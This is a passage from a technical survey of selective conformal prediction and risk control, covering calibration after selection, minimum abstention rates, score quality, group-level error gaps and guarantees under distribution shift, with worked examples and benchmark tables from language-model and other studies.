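Coverage can fall far below its target among the cases a rule selects. In *Selective Conformal Inference with False Coverage-statement Rate Control*, Bao, Huo and colleagues (2023) predicted house prices with intervals calibrated for 90% coverage. Among the houses their rule selected, the intervals contained the true price only 61.5% of the time. Their method raised this to 91.4%.

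### Calibrating on the accepted cases

Bao and colleagues apply the same threshold to the calibration cases and calibrate only on the accepted ones. This works without further conditions if the threshold is fixed in advance, because the accepted calibration cases and an accepted new case then come from the same population. A threshold computed from the data needs more care.

Suppose there are three calibration cases, and the system accepts any case that scores no higher than the lowest of them. It then accepts one calibration case, and any new case it accepts has a lower score and so looks safer. The two accepted cases are therefore not exchangeable. If the threshold is instead the second-lowest score among all four cases, including the new one, the system accepts the two lowest-scoring cases. An accepted new case is then equally likely to have the lowest or the second-lowest score.

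Xu, Guo and Wei (2025), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, prove the general result that accepted cases are exchangeable with one another if the selection rule is symmetric, meaning that the order of the cases doesn't affect which ones it accepts. If we swap two accepted cases, a symmetric rule still accepts the same positions. Both arrangements were equally probable before selection, so they remain equally probable after it.

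Bao and colleagues prove that, for a symmetric threshold and independent cases, a selected case's interval misses the truth with probability at most α. Their method also controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported sets in a batch that miss the truth, counted as zero when no sets are reported. This rate is the prediction-set version of the false discovery rate and has the same weakness in small batches. Jin and Ren (2024) point out in *Confidence on the Focal* that with a single new case, ordinary 1 − α prediction sets already control this rate under any selection rule.

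Some common rules are not symmetric. For example, if a company follows up the K lowest-scoring candidates in a batch, the threshold depends only on the new cases. Bao and colleagues correct for this by accepting calibration cases up to the (K+1)th lowest score in the batch. A new case is among the K lowest exactly when it scores below the Kth lowest of the other new cases. For a selected case, that score is the (K+1)th lowest in the whole batch, so the calibration cases have to meet the same threshold.

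A test of this method on simulated data used 200 calibration cases, a 10% target and 200 new cases, of which K = 60 were selected. An older correction instead widens every interval according to the share of cases selected. Here it uses 97% intervals, because 10% × 60/200 is 3%.

| Calibration | Intervals that miss | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 15.3% | 9.9 |
| Selected cases only | 9.7% | 12.1 |
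| All cases, with wider intervals | 4.9% | 15.1 |

Jin and Ren's method works with any rule that ignores the order of the calibration cases. It calibrates only on cases that the rule would have accepted if they had traded places with the new case. In the example with three calibration cases and the lowest score as the threshold, none qualifies, because after the trade the new case's lower score would become the threshold. With no cases to calibrate on, the method must return every label. Rules for streams often depend on the order of the cases, and *Online Selective Conformal Prediction with Asymmetric Rules* (2026) handles such rules with a permutation test.

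### Selective conformal risk control

Xu and colleagues extend calibration on accepted cases to any bounded loss that never increases as the prediction sets grow, and they add a minimum acceptance rate. Their main version, SCRC-T, is "transductive" (hence the T), meaning the calibration uses the new case's input.

The first step sets the score threshold without using labels. It pools the scores of the calibration cases and the new case, and takes the lowest threshold that accepts the required share of them. With 99 calibration cases and a required share of 70%, the threshold is the 70th lowest of the 100 scores. The new case is equally likely to have any rank, so the system accepts it with probability at least 70%.

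The second step applies the conformal risk control rule to the accepted calibration cases. Each prediction set contains every label whose predicted probability reaches a cut-off, and the rule lowers the cut-off until the total loss is small enough. With the standard form of the rule, the expected loss on an accepted new case is at most α. This bounds the selective risk for one case at a time, which the batch methods could not do.

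If no scores are tied, SCRC-T doesn't have to be recalibrated for every new case, which Xu and colleagues regard as its main drawback, because the recalculation gives the same lists each time. In the example, the system accepts a new case exactly when it scores below the 70th lowest calibration score. The other accepted cases are then always the 69 calibration cases with the lowest scores. A user can calibrate the lists on those 69 once and keep the result, with the same guarantee.

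### A rounding error

The published rule rounds (m+1)α up, allowing a total loss of ⌈(m+1)α⌉ − 1 across the m accepted calibration cases. The standard rule allows (m+1)α − 1, which for losses of 0 or 1 is equivalent to rounding (m+1)α down before subtracting 1.

With m = 30 and α = 5%, (m+1)α is 1.55. The standard rule allows no misses, but the published rule allows one. Under the published rule, a new case's list misses whenever the case is one of the two, out of 31, that need the longest lists. The probability of this is 2/31, or 6.5%, which is above the 5% target, so the theorem is false as stated.

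The proof cites the standard argument for conformal risk control, but with the published count that argument only bounds the miss rate by ⌈(m+1)α⌉/(m+1), which can exceed α by up to, but not including, 1/(m+1). The excess matters most for small samples. At a 5% target, the published algorithm can run with as few as 20 accepted cases, where the miss rate can reach 2/21, or 9.5%. With 5,000 accepted cases, the excess is below 0.02 percentage points. Using the standard count repairs the proof.

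### Searching for shorter lists

The first step gives the strictest threshold that accepts enough cases, but a looser one might allow shorter lists. Xu and colleagues therefore raise the score threshold in small increments, recalibrate the lists each time, and keep the pair of settings with the strictest cut-off for including a label.

This search uses the calibration labels, but the new case has no known label, so the chosen threshold is no longer symmetric. Xu and colleagues' theorem requires a fixed or symmetric threshold, so it does not cover the pair that the search returns. The guarantee on the acceptance rate still holds because the search only raises the threshold, so any case that the first threshold would accept is still accepted.

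The guarantee on the loss no longer holds, because the search tends to select thresholds where the calibration cases happened to be easy. Suppose the score is unrelated to difficulty and the search compares two thresholds, which accept 39 and 59 calibration cases. At a 5% target, the rule allows one miss for the first and two for the second, and either threshold alone gives an expected miss rate of exactly 5%. Keeping whichever threshold gives the stricter cut-off raises the expected miss rate to 5.7%, and comparing more thresholds would raise it further.

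One remedy is to run the search on separate labelled cases and then calibrate on fresh ones, using the higher of the thresholds from the search and the first step, which keeps the rule symmetric. Another remedy is Yu and Liu's joint certificate, which remains valid after a search on the calibration cases, provided the score comes from other data.

Xu and colleagues note that when the score and the prediction sets come from the same class probabilities, a looser threshold usually lets in harder cases and makes the sets larger. The first threshold is then usually the best one, so many users could skip the search.

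### Reusing the thresholds

SCRC-I (for "inductive") computes the score threshold from the calibration cases alone and uses it for all new cases. The accepted calibration cases are then not quite exchangeable with an accepted new case, so Xu and colleagues count abstentions as zero loss, calibrate the lists on all n cases to limit the marginal accepted risk, and divide by the acceptance rate.

The true acceptance rate is unknown, so the method uses a lower bound, the observed rate minus √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). With 10,000 calibration cases, an observed rate of 70% and δ = 10%, the lower bound is 68.8%. To keep the selective risk at or below 10%, the rule therefore limits the marginal accepted risk to 10% × 68.8% = 6.88%.

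The proof by Xu and colleagues does not establish their claim that the selective risk is then at most α with probability 1 − δ over the calibration set. The lower bound on the acceptance rate holds with probability 1 − δ, but conformal risk control limits the marginal accepted risk only on average over calibration sets. In the example just given, with a loss of 1 for each miss and no ties, the selective risk would average about 9.8%, with a standard deviation of about 0.36 percentage points across calibration sets. It would exceed 10% for about 31% of calibration sets, three times the allowed share.

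A high-probability guarantee also requires an upper confidence bound on the loss of the accepted cases. If the user sets the score threshold on separate data, the exact binomial bound is sufficient for losses of 0 or 1. Because longer lists can only reduce the loss, the user does not need to correct for trying many list lengths.

### The benchmark results

Xu and colleagues tested both versions on CIFAR-10 and on more than 35,000 photographs of retinas, which clinicians had graded from 0 to 4 for damage caused by diabetes. For the retina photographs, they used a loss suited to ordered grades. They varied the acceptance target with the risk limit fixed at 10%, then varied the risk limit with the acceptance target fixed at 70%, and repeated each experiment 100 times. In every setting, both versions met the acceptance target and the risk limit on average.

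The table gives the results for SCRC-I with a 10% risk limit and a 70% acceptance target. SCRC-T performed almost identically but produced slightly shorter lists.

| δ | CIFAR-10: mean loss | CIFAR-10: labels per list (of 10) | Retinas: mean loss | Retinas: grades per list (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.54% | 2.460 | 9.31% | 2.569 |
| 5% | 9.60% | 2.451 | 9.35% | 2.567 |
| 10% | 9.64% | 2.446 | 9.37% | 2.566 |

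These averages do not show how often the risk for a single calibration set exceeded 10%, so they cannot reveal the problem with SCRC-I's guarantee. They would not show the rounding error either, because the datasets were large.

Accepted images had much shorter lists than rejected ones, so the scores identified easier cases. When Xu and colleagues selected images at random instead, list length did not depend on how many they accepted. Scoring images by the entropy of the class probabilities, which measures how evenly probability is spread across the classes, gave shorter lists than scoring them by the gap between the two most probable classes.

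The lists are not very useful. On the retina photographs, they covered half of the scale on average. On CIFAR-10, the network that Geifman and El-Yaniv used was wrong on about 6.5% of images, so it could have met a 10% limit by predicting a single class for every image. The classifier in this experiment must have been much weaker, and a better one would probably have helped more than the choice between SCRC-T and SCRC-I.

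### Accepting only informative lists

Selective conformal risk control fixes the acceptance rate and lets the prediction sets grow until they meet the risk limit. A user who has no use for large sets may prefer to fix what counts as informative, such as a set of at most two labels or an interval entirely above some value, and abstain whenever the system cannot provide such a set. Gazin, Heller and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control*, developed the first methods that both guarantee informative sets and control the false coverage rate.

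Calibrating again after selection does not solve this problem, because it can make the selected lists uninformative. In the example with 30 photographs, Jin and Ren's correction reduced the misses among the 21 selected lists from three to two, but five of those lists grew to include all three classes.

Gazin and colleagues' basic method, InfoSP, finds, for each case, the strictest error level at which the list is still informative. It treats these levels as p-values and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to decide which cases to accept. It then builds the accepted lists at a single, stricter error level. On the 30 photographs, it reported 12 lists, one of which left out the correct label.

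Li and colleagues' method, SCIP (Selective Conformal Inference for Informative Predictions), first gives every case an informative list, such as its two most probable classes, and a trust score, such as the estimated probability that the list contains the true label. Each list is either right or wrong, so SCIP can then use conformal selection almost unchanged to choose which lists to report, ranking them by trust score.

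The false coverage rate is then at most α if the cases are exchangeable and the rules for building and scoring the lists treat calibration and new cases alike. SCIP reported lists for 21 of the 30 photographs, and two of those lists omitted the correct answer.

Li and colleagues also tested SCIP on 10,000 pairs of drugs and target proteins, 6,000 of them new cases. An interval was informative if it lay entirely above the median binding strength. The target was 20%, and the results are averages over 100 random splits.

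| Method | Intervals reported | Share that miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary intervals, keeping the informative ones | 352 | 35.0% |
| InfoSCOP (InfoSP with an initial screening step), best of three settings | 31 | 5.3% |
| SCIP | 215 | 20.6% |

SCIP used almost exactly its full error budget and reported about seven times as many intervals as the best version of InfoSCOP. It still accepted fewer than 4% of the pairs, although about half of all pairs must have been above the median.

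A better trust score could raise that share. Li and colleagues prove that, among rules that apply a cut-off to a trust score, the best score for reporting many lists is the true probability that each list contains the right answer. Their result uses a slightly different error rate, the expected number of misses divided by the expected number of lists. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (Solomon, Roquain and colleagues, 2026) also starts from the policy that would be best if the probabilities were known, then calibrates it to control the false coverage rate in finite samples. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) instead trains a model to predict, set intervals and decide when to abstain jointly, and leaves calibration on the accepted cases as a possible extension.

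## How often must a system abstain to meet its target?

In the thousand-question example, the model gets 200 answers wrong. To bring the selective risk down to 5%, the system must withhold at least 158 answers, even if every one it withholds is wrong. That leaves 42 errors in 842 answers, just under 5%. Withholding 157 would leave 43 errors in 843 answers, just over 5%.

Kotte gives the general form of this minimum. Let μ be the base risk, α the target, M the largest possible loss and a the acceptance rate. Accepted cases contribute at most αa to the average loss over all cases, and the withheld ones would have contributed at most M(1 − a). Together they make up the base risk, so

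μ ≤ αa + M(1 − a).

If μ is above α, rearranging gives

abstention rate ≥ (μ − α) / (M − α).

With μ = 0.20, α = 0.05 and M = 1, the system must abstain on at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of cases. In one of Kotte's tests, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model had a base risk of 0.24 when picking out names in news articles. To meet a 10% target, it must abstain on at least 0.14/0.90, or 15.6%, of cases.

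The derivation makes no assumption about the score or the calibration method, so better calibration cannot reduce abstention below the floor. Only a better model or a looser target can lower the floor itself. Because the user has to estimate μ, Kotte includes an allowance for sampling error, which lowers the floor by about 4.3 percentage points with 1,000 labelled cases, a 10% target and δ = 10%.

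A smaller M raises the floor, because each withheld case then removes less loss. If no loss can exceed 0.5, the floor in the first example rises from 15.8% to 33%. Estimating M from the largest loss in a sample may overstate the floor, because larger losses may be possible. For losses between 0 and 1, setting M = 1 avoids this.

### Why most systems abstain more than the minimum

A system reaches the floor only if every withheld case has the maximum loss. There are always enough such cases when each output is either right or wrong, but not always when losses can fall in between. Suppose losses are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the target is 25%. The floor is 33%, but even someone who knew every loss would have to withhold half the cases, because the accepted half, with losses between 0 and 0.5, already averages 25%. No score can remove this gap of 17 percentage points, because it comes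 from the spread of the losses.

Any abstention beyond the floor comes from imperfect ranking. In the thousand-question example, the system accepted 400 answers at a selective risk of 5%. If that is the most it can accept, it abstains on 60% of cases, about 44 points above the floor of 15.8%. Because each answer in this example is either right or wrong, the whole gap comes from the score ranking some right answers as riskier than wrong ones.

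Better scores can close only part of this gap, because a score is computed without the true label. If every question had the same 20% chance of a wrong answer, even the best possible score couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the system could satisfy the guarantee only by abstaining on every question, as in the counterexample to LEC's theorem.

In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) call such a certificate "vacuously safe". Like Yu and Liu, they add a minimum acceptance rate, and their method issues a certificate only if it can establish both limits. Promising an acceptance rate closer to the highest achievable one requires more labelled cases. In their simulations, halving the gap between the two rates roughly quadrupled the number needed.

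### What makes a good score

Bai and Jin proved for large samples that when cases are equally useful, the best score ranks them by expected loss. Only the order matters, so a score can be ideal even if it is badly calibrated as a probability.

If some cases are worth more than others, the best ranking for a marginal target orders them by expected loss divided by expected reward, lowest first, without subtracting α as the ranking for batches does. A case with an expected loss of 6% and a reward of 3 has a ratio of 2%, so it comes before a case with an expected loss of 4% and a reward of 1.

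Changing the score can greatly change how often a system must abstain, even with the same model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With the average log-likelihood as the score, the system could answer only 0.9% of questions at a 10% error rate. Using the model's check of its own answers as the score raised this to 46.3%. But on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the total log-likelihood did better than self-checking, so users need to compare scores on their own task.

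*Safety-Flag* (2026) compared confidence-based and random abstention for six models that moderate content, with each model abstaining on half the items. Confidence-based abstention reduced the error rate from 13.6% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 46.4% to 33.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. A confidence score that ranked every wrong output below every correct one would have removed all errors for both models, since each was wrong on fewer than half the items.

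Kotte compared scores by their AUROC, the chance that a score ranks a random wrong output as riskier than a random right one. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. The best general-purpose score was the share of ten sampled outputs that matched the main one, with AUROCs from 0.60 to 0.82. Scores based on token probabilities were close to 0.5 for finding names. Combining scores raised the AUROC by only 0.004 on average and never certified a case that no single score could.

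With a poor score, a stricter threshold can even lower accuracy on the accepted cases. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) shows that a stricter threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if, for any two thresholds, the cases between them are wrong at least as often as the cases the stricter one accepts. In a test on film ratings, the number of past ratings was a good score when the main problem was a lack of data. But when the test ratings came from a later period, stricter thresholds on that score lowered accuracy as often as random abstention did.

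### Base risks in Kotte's tests

The table gives Kotte's base risks and the minimum abstention they imply at a 10% target. The averages cover five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

| Dataset | Task | Average base risk | Minimum abstention | Base risk, 72B model | Minimum abstention, 72B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL | names in news | 35.6% | 28.4% | 24% | 15.6% |
| Few-NERD | names in Wikipedia | 54.0% | 48.9% | 43% | 36.7% |
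| WNUT | names in social media | 48.0% | 42.2% | 40% | 33.3% |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 44.1% | 37.9% | 27% | 18.9% |
| Natural Questions | search queries | 80.4% | 78.2% | 70% | 66.7% |
| MMLU, sciences | multiple choice | 51.6% | 46.2% | 28% | 20.0% |
| MMLU, humanities | multiple choice | 33.3% | 25.9% | 17% | 7.8% |
| JSON extraction | filling in fields | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the 10% target, the betting test certified 19 of 22 combinations of model and score for JSON extraction. Kotte's three main methods certified none of the 157 combinations for the other tasks.

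Kotte attributes these failures to the floor, but the floor alone does not explain them. With only the floor as a limit, an average model could still accept about 72% of the CoNLL cases and 62% of the TriviaQA questions. Weak scores, the safety margins in the bounds and the order of testing must account for the rest.

The best method certified somewhat more combinations at looser targets. At a 30% target, it certified 16% of the combinations for finding names, 8% for answering questions and 11% for multiple choice. At 40%, it certified 28%, 13% and 19%. Kotte suggests using such targets for triage, but a 40% target allows up to two wrong answers in every five.

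Some of the remaining failures were probably avoidable. With a base risk of 35.6% and about 2,070 calibration cases, the Hoeffding bound for accepting every CoNLL case is 38.3%, which would meet a 40% target without any abstention, whatever the score. But Kotte's fixed-sequence search stops at the first threshold that fails, so a poor score can end the search before it reaches the threshold that accepts every case.

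### Stronger models

Kotte's open-weight models are well behind the best models of late 2026. The formula for the floor applies to any model, but the base risks are specific to Kotte's models. Tests of newer models measure how errors fall with abstention, but they do not certify a limit on selective risk.

*MuninAI* (2026) tested three newer open-weight models with and without a framework that lets them work as research agents. Without the framework, gpt-oss-20b attempted 84.4% of questions and got 51.8% of those wrong. With it, the model attempted 62.8% and got 10.4% of those wrong. Correct answers rose from about 41% to 56% of all questions, so the framework must have improved the answers as well as withholding bad ones. For Qwen3.6 and Qwen3.8, the framework cut the error rate by a factor of eight to eleven and lowered the share of questions attempted by at most four percentage points.

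The choice of score still matters for stronger models. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (2026) tested Anthropic's Opus and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 200 cases. On the paper's measure of how much abstention reduces errors, the raw model outputs reached 0.19 for Opus and 0.21 for GPT-5.5. A method for combining uncertainty estimates raised both to 0.35, while a simple word-frequency method reached 0.39.

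A low error rate doesn't guarantee a useful score either. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of tools that detect fabricated citations, language models raised fewer false alarms when they abstained on uncertain entries, but bibtex-updater, a conventional tool, had a false-alarm rate of about 5% whether or not it abstained. Such a tool can meet a 10% target without abstaining, but abstention will not help it meet a 2% target.

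### Who bears the errors

A system can meet its overall error target while doing very poorly on one group. Suppose it accepts 900 cases from one group and 100 from another, with a 5% target for errors among accepted cases. It can make 50 errors and still meet the target, even if all 50 are in the smaller group, which would then have a 50% error rate.

| Group | Accepted | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
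| A | 900 | 18 | 2% |
| B | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Both | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% |

The overall error rate of 4.8% meets the target, but people in group B get a wrong answer 30% of the time. A larger calibration set would only make the estimate of the overall rate more precise.

Salem and colleagues found large differences of this kind between three difficulty levels of ARC-Challenge questions. With a single threshold and a 10% limit on the error rate, the worst-affected level exceeded the limit in 70% to 96% of trials, depending on the model and the mix of questions. They also report a figure of 47% for a shift towards harder questions. They sometimes describe it as a failure rate for groups, but it seems to be the share of trials in which the overall error rate exceeded 10%. The overall error rate averaged 9.9% in that test, so it would have exceeded 10% in about half the trials.

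One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each group, but small groups may have too few calibration cases. Salem and colleagues' hierarchical method, published in July 2026, arranges groups in a tree, for example, from all questions to subjects to difficulty levels within each subject. It calibrates the smallest groups first. If a new case fails its own group's threshold, or that group has none, the system tries the next larger group. It abstains if no threshold accepts the case.

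The larger groups receive only the cases that the smaller groups did not accept, which tend to be harder, so the method calibrates each larger group on those leftover cases. It also divides the failure probability δ equally among all the groups, so all the limits should hold together with probability at least 1 − δ.

### Gaps in the group guarantee

The theorem does not fully protect each group because it limits only the average error rate among the leftover cases that a larger group's threshold accepts. That average can stay within the limit even when one smaller group has a high error rate. Suppose the top-level threshold accepts 90 leftover medium questions with two errors and ten leftover hard questions with five errors. The combined error rate is 7%, within a 10% limit, but half of the hard answers are wrong.

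The proof also does not account for selection, even though the method chooses the largest of 100 thresholds that passes for each group. Fixed-sequence testing would fix this part of the proof.

In most experiments, Salem and colleagues reused the same calibration cases at every level of the tree, which is a further weakness. They estimate that this adds less than one percentage point to the failure probability on average, but as much as 34 points in the worst case on ARC-Challenge. Using separate calibration data for each level would avoid the problem, but it reduced acceptance by 0.6 to 5.5 points in their tests.

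### What group limits cost

With δ = 5% and a 10% target, a single group needs at least 29 accepted calibration cases, all of them correct. Splitting δ equally across five groups leaves 1% for each and raises the minimum to 44 per group. For 57 subjects with three difficulty levels each, the tree has 229 groups, and each needs at least 81 correct accepted cases. The 171 smallest groups would then need almost 14,000 accepted cases in total, and any errors would raise that number.

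The next table shows results on ARC-Challenge, with about 586 questions for calibration and a 10% target.

| Model | One threshold: accepted | One threshold: wrong among accepted | Hierarchical: accepted | Hierarchical: wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 7.0% | 47.8% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 6.7% | 47.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 5.4% | 8.4% | 2.5% |

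With the hierarchical method, the overall error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 0% to 3% of trials, down from 9% to 11%. But the method also reduced the share of accepted questions by 21 to 37 percentage points, and its error rates were far below the limit.

Salem and colleagues tested whether using groups helped by comparing the method with a single stricter threshold that accepted the same share of questions. The two protected the worst-affected group about equally well in five of six comparisons, so most of the improvement came from abstaining more often.

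This comparison probably understates the value of group thresholds. Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the same score that decides which questions to accept, so a stricter overall threshold already removes the hard questions first. Group thresholds should help more when the same score corresponds to different error rates in different groups, for example if a model is equally confident in two languages but makes more mistakes in one.

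On the harder MMLU-Pro questions, Qwen and Gemma had base risks above 56% and answered almost none of them. The lowest possible abstention rate at a 10% target is about 51%, so in principle they could have answered nearly half the questions if the scores had separated right answers from wrong ones.

Holding every group to the same error limit also gives groups unequal access to answers, because the minimum abstention rate depends on each group's base risk. With a 10% target, the system must abstain on at least 44% of cases from a group with a base risk of 50%, but may not need to abstain at all for a group with a base risk of 5%. A group that receives no answers still counts as meeting the limit, so reports need to include each group's acceptance rate alongside its error rate.

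### Evidence from sound and image detectors

Weak scores and hidden groups cause similar problems outside language models. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) tested detectors that identify faulty machines by sound and detectors that identify AI-generated images.

Half of the sound recordings came from faulty machines, and the scores had AUROCs of only 0.60 to 0.65. At targets of up to 20%, every certified rule abstained on almost all recordings, although the minimum abstention rate for a 20% target is 37.5%. Thresholds chosen without a safety margin did accept some recordings, but they exceeded their targets in 20% to 68% of random splits.

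The image detector was better, with an AUROC of 0.835. The exact binomial bound let it accept 10% of images at a 20% target and 72% at a 40% target. About 47% of the images were fakes, so a perfect detector could have accepted two-thirds of all images at the 20% target.

Error rates also varied widely around the average, depending on the image generator. At the threshold for the 20% target, the error rate was 0% to 2% for images from BigGAN and GLIDE, but 23% to 30% for those from Midjourney and VQDM. Zhou and Wang then calibrated the rule on four generators and tested it on three others. The error rate never exceeded the target when the test included at most one of the three hardest generators. It exceeded the target in 21% of runs with two of them and in every run with all three.

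As a remedy, they calibrated a threshold for each known group and applied the strictest one to every case. In simulated data with a 10% target, this cut the share of runs that exceeded the target from 27% to 1%, but acceptance fell from 62% to 2%. Each group had only 200 calibration cases, and certifying any threshold required at least 83 accepted cases without an error. For the image detector at a 40% target, acceptance fell from 70% to 3%. The strictest threshold still has no guarantee for a new generator, which may be harder to detect than any in the calibration set.

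## What happens to the guarantee when the data distribution changes?

Suppose the calibration cases for a question-answering system are 80% easy and 20% hard. At the chosen threshold, the marginal accepted risk is 1% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones. The overall risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%, which meets a 3% target. If users then start asking easy and hard questions equally often, the risk rises to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 10% = 5.5%, even though the model and threshold haven't changed.

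The guarantee does not cover this situation, because the calibration cases and the new ones are no longer exchangeable. More calibration cases from the old mix would only give a more precise estimate of the 2.8%. A user's options for handling a distribution shift depend on what changed and how much they know about the change.

### Reweighting the calibration cases

In the example, the mix of questions changed, but the model is as likely as before to get any given question right. This is a covariate shift, which means that the distribution of the inputs (the covariates) changes while the probability of each label given the input stays the same.

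We can correct for a covariate shift by weighting each calibration case by how common its kind is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. If easy questions make up 80% of calibration and 50% of use, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for an easy question and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for a hard one. With 1,000 calibration questions, the system accepts 8 wrong answers to easy questions and 20 to hard ones. After weighting, these count as 5 and 50. The weights of all 1,000 questions add up to 1,000, so the estimated risk is 55/1,000, or 5.5%.

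The correction makes the estimate less precise, because it now depends heavily on only 200 hard questions. A common measure of this loss is the effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 1,000²/1,562.5 = 640, so the 1,000 weighted cases are roughly as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. This is only a rough guide, because it doesn't account for where the errors are. Most of them are on the heavily weighted hard questions, so the estimate is only about as precise as one from 440 questions in the new mix.

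### The weighted rule

Angelopoulos and colleagues built such weights into conformal risk control. For a new case with input x, their rule picks the smallest λ (the least cautious setting) for which

[w(X₁)L₁(λ) + … + w(Xₙ)Lₙ(λ) + w(x)B] / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)] ≤ α,

where w is the weight and B is the largest possible loss. With equal weights, this is the original rule.

The proof needs only one change. When the cases are exchangeable, each of the n + 1 cases is equally likely to be the new one. Under a covariate shift, that probability is proportional to the case's weight, so a hard question is four times as likely as an easy one to be the new case. The expected loss on the new case is then the weighted average of the losses.

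Because the formula includes the new case's own weight, the threshold can differ from case to case. At the old threshold, the left side of the formula is 5.56% for an easy new question and 5.74% for a hard one. Both exceed a 3% target, so the system would need a stricter threshold for either question. With a 5.6% target, it could keep the old threshold for easy questions but not for hard ones.

A single unusual case can also have enough weight to exceed the risk target by itself. If the calibration weights total 1,000 and the target is 3%, the system has to abstain on any case with a weight above about 31.

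### When the weights are wrong

Users can estimate the weights without new labels by training a classifier to tell calibration inputs from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, a hard question has a 5/7 probability of being new, and the odds of 5 to 2 give the weight of 2.5. Only the ratios between the weights have to be right, because multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the rule.

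Errors in the weights cause errors in the risk estimate. Suppose the user thinks that hard questions make up 35% of the new mix, when the true share is 50%. The weighted risk estimate for the old threshold is then 4.15%, which meets a 4.5% target, but the true risk is 5.5%. The theorem assumes known weights, and Angelopoulos and colleagues left the effect of estimating them to future research.

Weights cannot help with kinds of cases that never occur in the calibration population. If a tenth of the new questions are in a language missing from that population, the error rate on those questions could be anything from 0% to 100%. Their true weight is infinite, so the rule should abstain on them, but their estimated weight may be far too small.

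Weighting also cannot correct for a change in how labels depend on inputs. Suppose the correct answers to many hard questions change over time, and the marginal accepted risk on hard questions rises from 10% to 20%. The overall risk is then 10.5%, but the weighted estimate is still 5.5%. Detecting the difference requires labels for new inputs.

### A benchmark with real engineering data

Both problems occur in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, October 2026), which tested 12 methods for making 95% prediction intervals on seven datasets. It compared random splits with a mild shift, in which the old and new data overlapped, and with a hard shift. In five datasets, the hard shift took the model beyond its training range, for example to concrete older than any it had been trained on. In the other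 two, the hard shift was to jet engines with a fault not seen in training and to an air-quality sensor's first winter.

On random splits, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6% of test cases in every dataset. Under the hard shift, average coverage fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always gave a finite interval, and no method ranked consistently above the others. Tuning a method on the old data did not help under the hard shift either, since improvement on the old data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvement on the new data.

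The twelfth method used weights for covariate shift and could abstain by returning an infinite interval. Its coverage stayed close to 95% on the cases it answered, but it abstained on 85% of cases under the hard shift and on 98% when the model had to go beyond its training range. Even then, its few finite intervals on the concrete data contained the true strength only 67% of the time.

Lawal and colleagues attribute the abstentions to small effective samples, since the method abstained just as often with exact weights as with estimated ones. For a 95% interval, the method must abstain if the new case has more than 5% of the total weight. The smallest dataset, on the resistance of yacht hulls, left only about 31 calibration cases under the hard shift, so the method had to abstain even when a new case had just 1.7 times the average calibration weight.

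The air-quality data show why a change in the relation between inputs and labels is harder to notice. Winter conditions and the ageing of the sensor had changed the pollution level that a given reading corresponded to, but the new inputs still looked similar to the old ones. At most 1.6% of the later readings fell outside the earlier range on any one input. The weighted method has no guarantee in this situation, and its weights give no reason to abstain.

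### Why selective risk needs two corrections

A shift can change how many cases the system accepts as well as how many errors it makes. Suppose the threshold in the example accepts 90% of easy questions and 40% of hard ones.

| | Calibration mix | New mix |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 80% | 65% |
| Marginal accepted risk | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| Selective risk | 3.5% | 8.5% |

If the user corrects the errors but keeps the old acceptance rate, the estimated selective risk is 5.5% ÷ 80%, or 6.9%. This estimate is too low because the system accepts fewer than 80% of the new questions.

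SCoRE, the method based on e-values, has an extension for distribution shift. For a single case, it makes the same decisions as the weighted rule above. For a batch, Bai and Jin weight the losses on the accepted calibration cases and count acceptances in the new batch, which need no weights because the batch already has the new mix. If 65% of the batch is accepted, the estimate is 5.5% ÷ 65%, or 8.5%, which is correct.

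The guarantees hold for any sample size when the weights are known, but when the weights are estimated, they hold only in the limit of large samples and only if the estimates converge to the true weights. Bai and Jin also describe a version that needs only the estimated weights or a model of the expected loss to converge to the truth.

SCoRE's drug-discovery test used estimated weights and involved only a mild shift. Bai and Jin created the shift by selecting test molecules according to molecular weight, with no molecule more than twice as likely to be selected as any other. In the question-answering example, the weights differ by a factor of four.

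### Certifying under covariate shift

In *Certify or Refuse* (August 2026), Liu and colleagues certify two limits under covariate shift with probability 1 − δ: a maximum selective risk and a minimum acceptance rate. For each calibration case, they compute

weight × A × (loss − α),

where A is 1 for an accepted case and 0 for an abstention. This is Yu and Liu's quantity multiplied by the weight, so it corrects errors and acceptances together. They then estimate the acceptance rate from unlabelled new cases, which need no weights.

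To estimate the weights, the user divides the inputs into groups in advance, such as the easy and hard questions, and compares each group's share of the old and new data. The method adds a safety margin for errors in these estimates. It assumes that the true weight is the same for every case in a group. That assumption fails if, for example, the new hard questions tend to be harder than the old hard questions.

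Liu and colleagues tested the method in 1,024 simulated settings, with at least 1,000 runs of each. The last column gives the number of settings where a method issued false certificates in significantly more than the allowed 5% of runs.

| Method | Settings with any certificate | Settings with too many false certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Known weights | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated weights, with safety margins | 8 | 0 |
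| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
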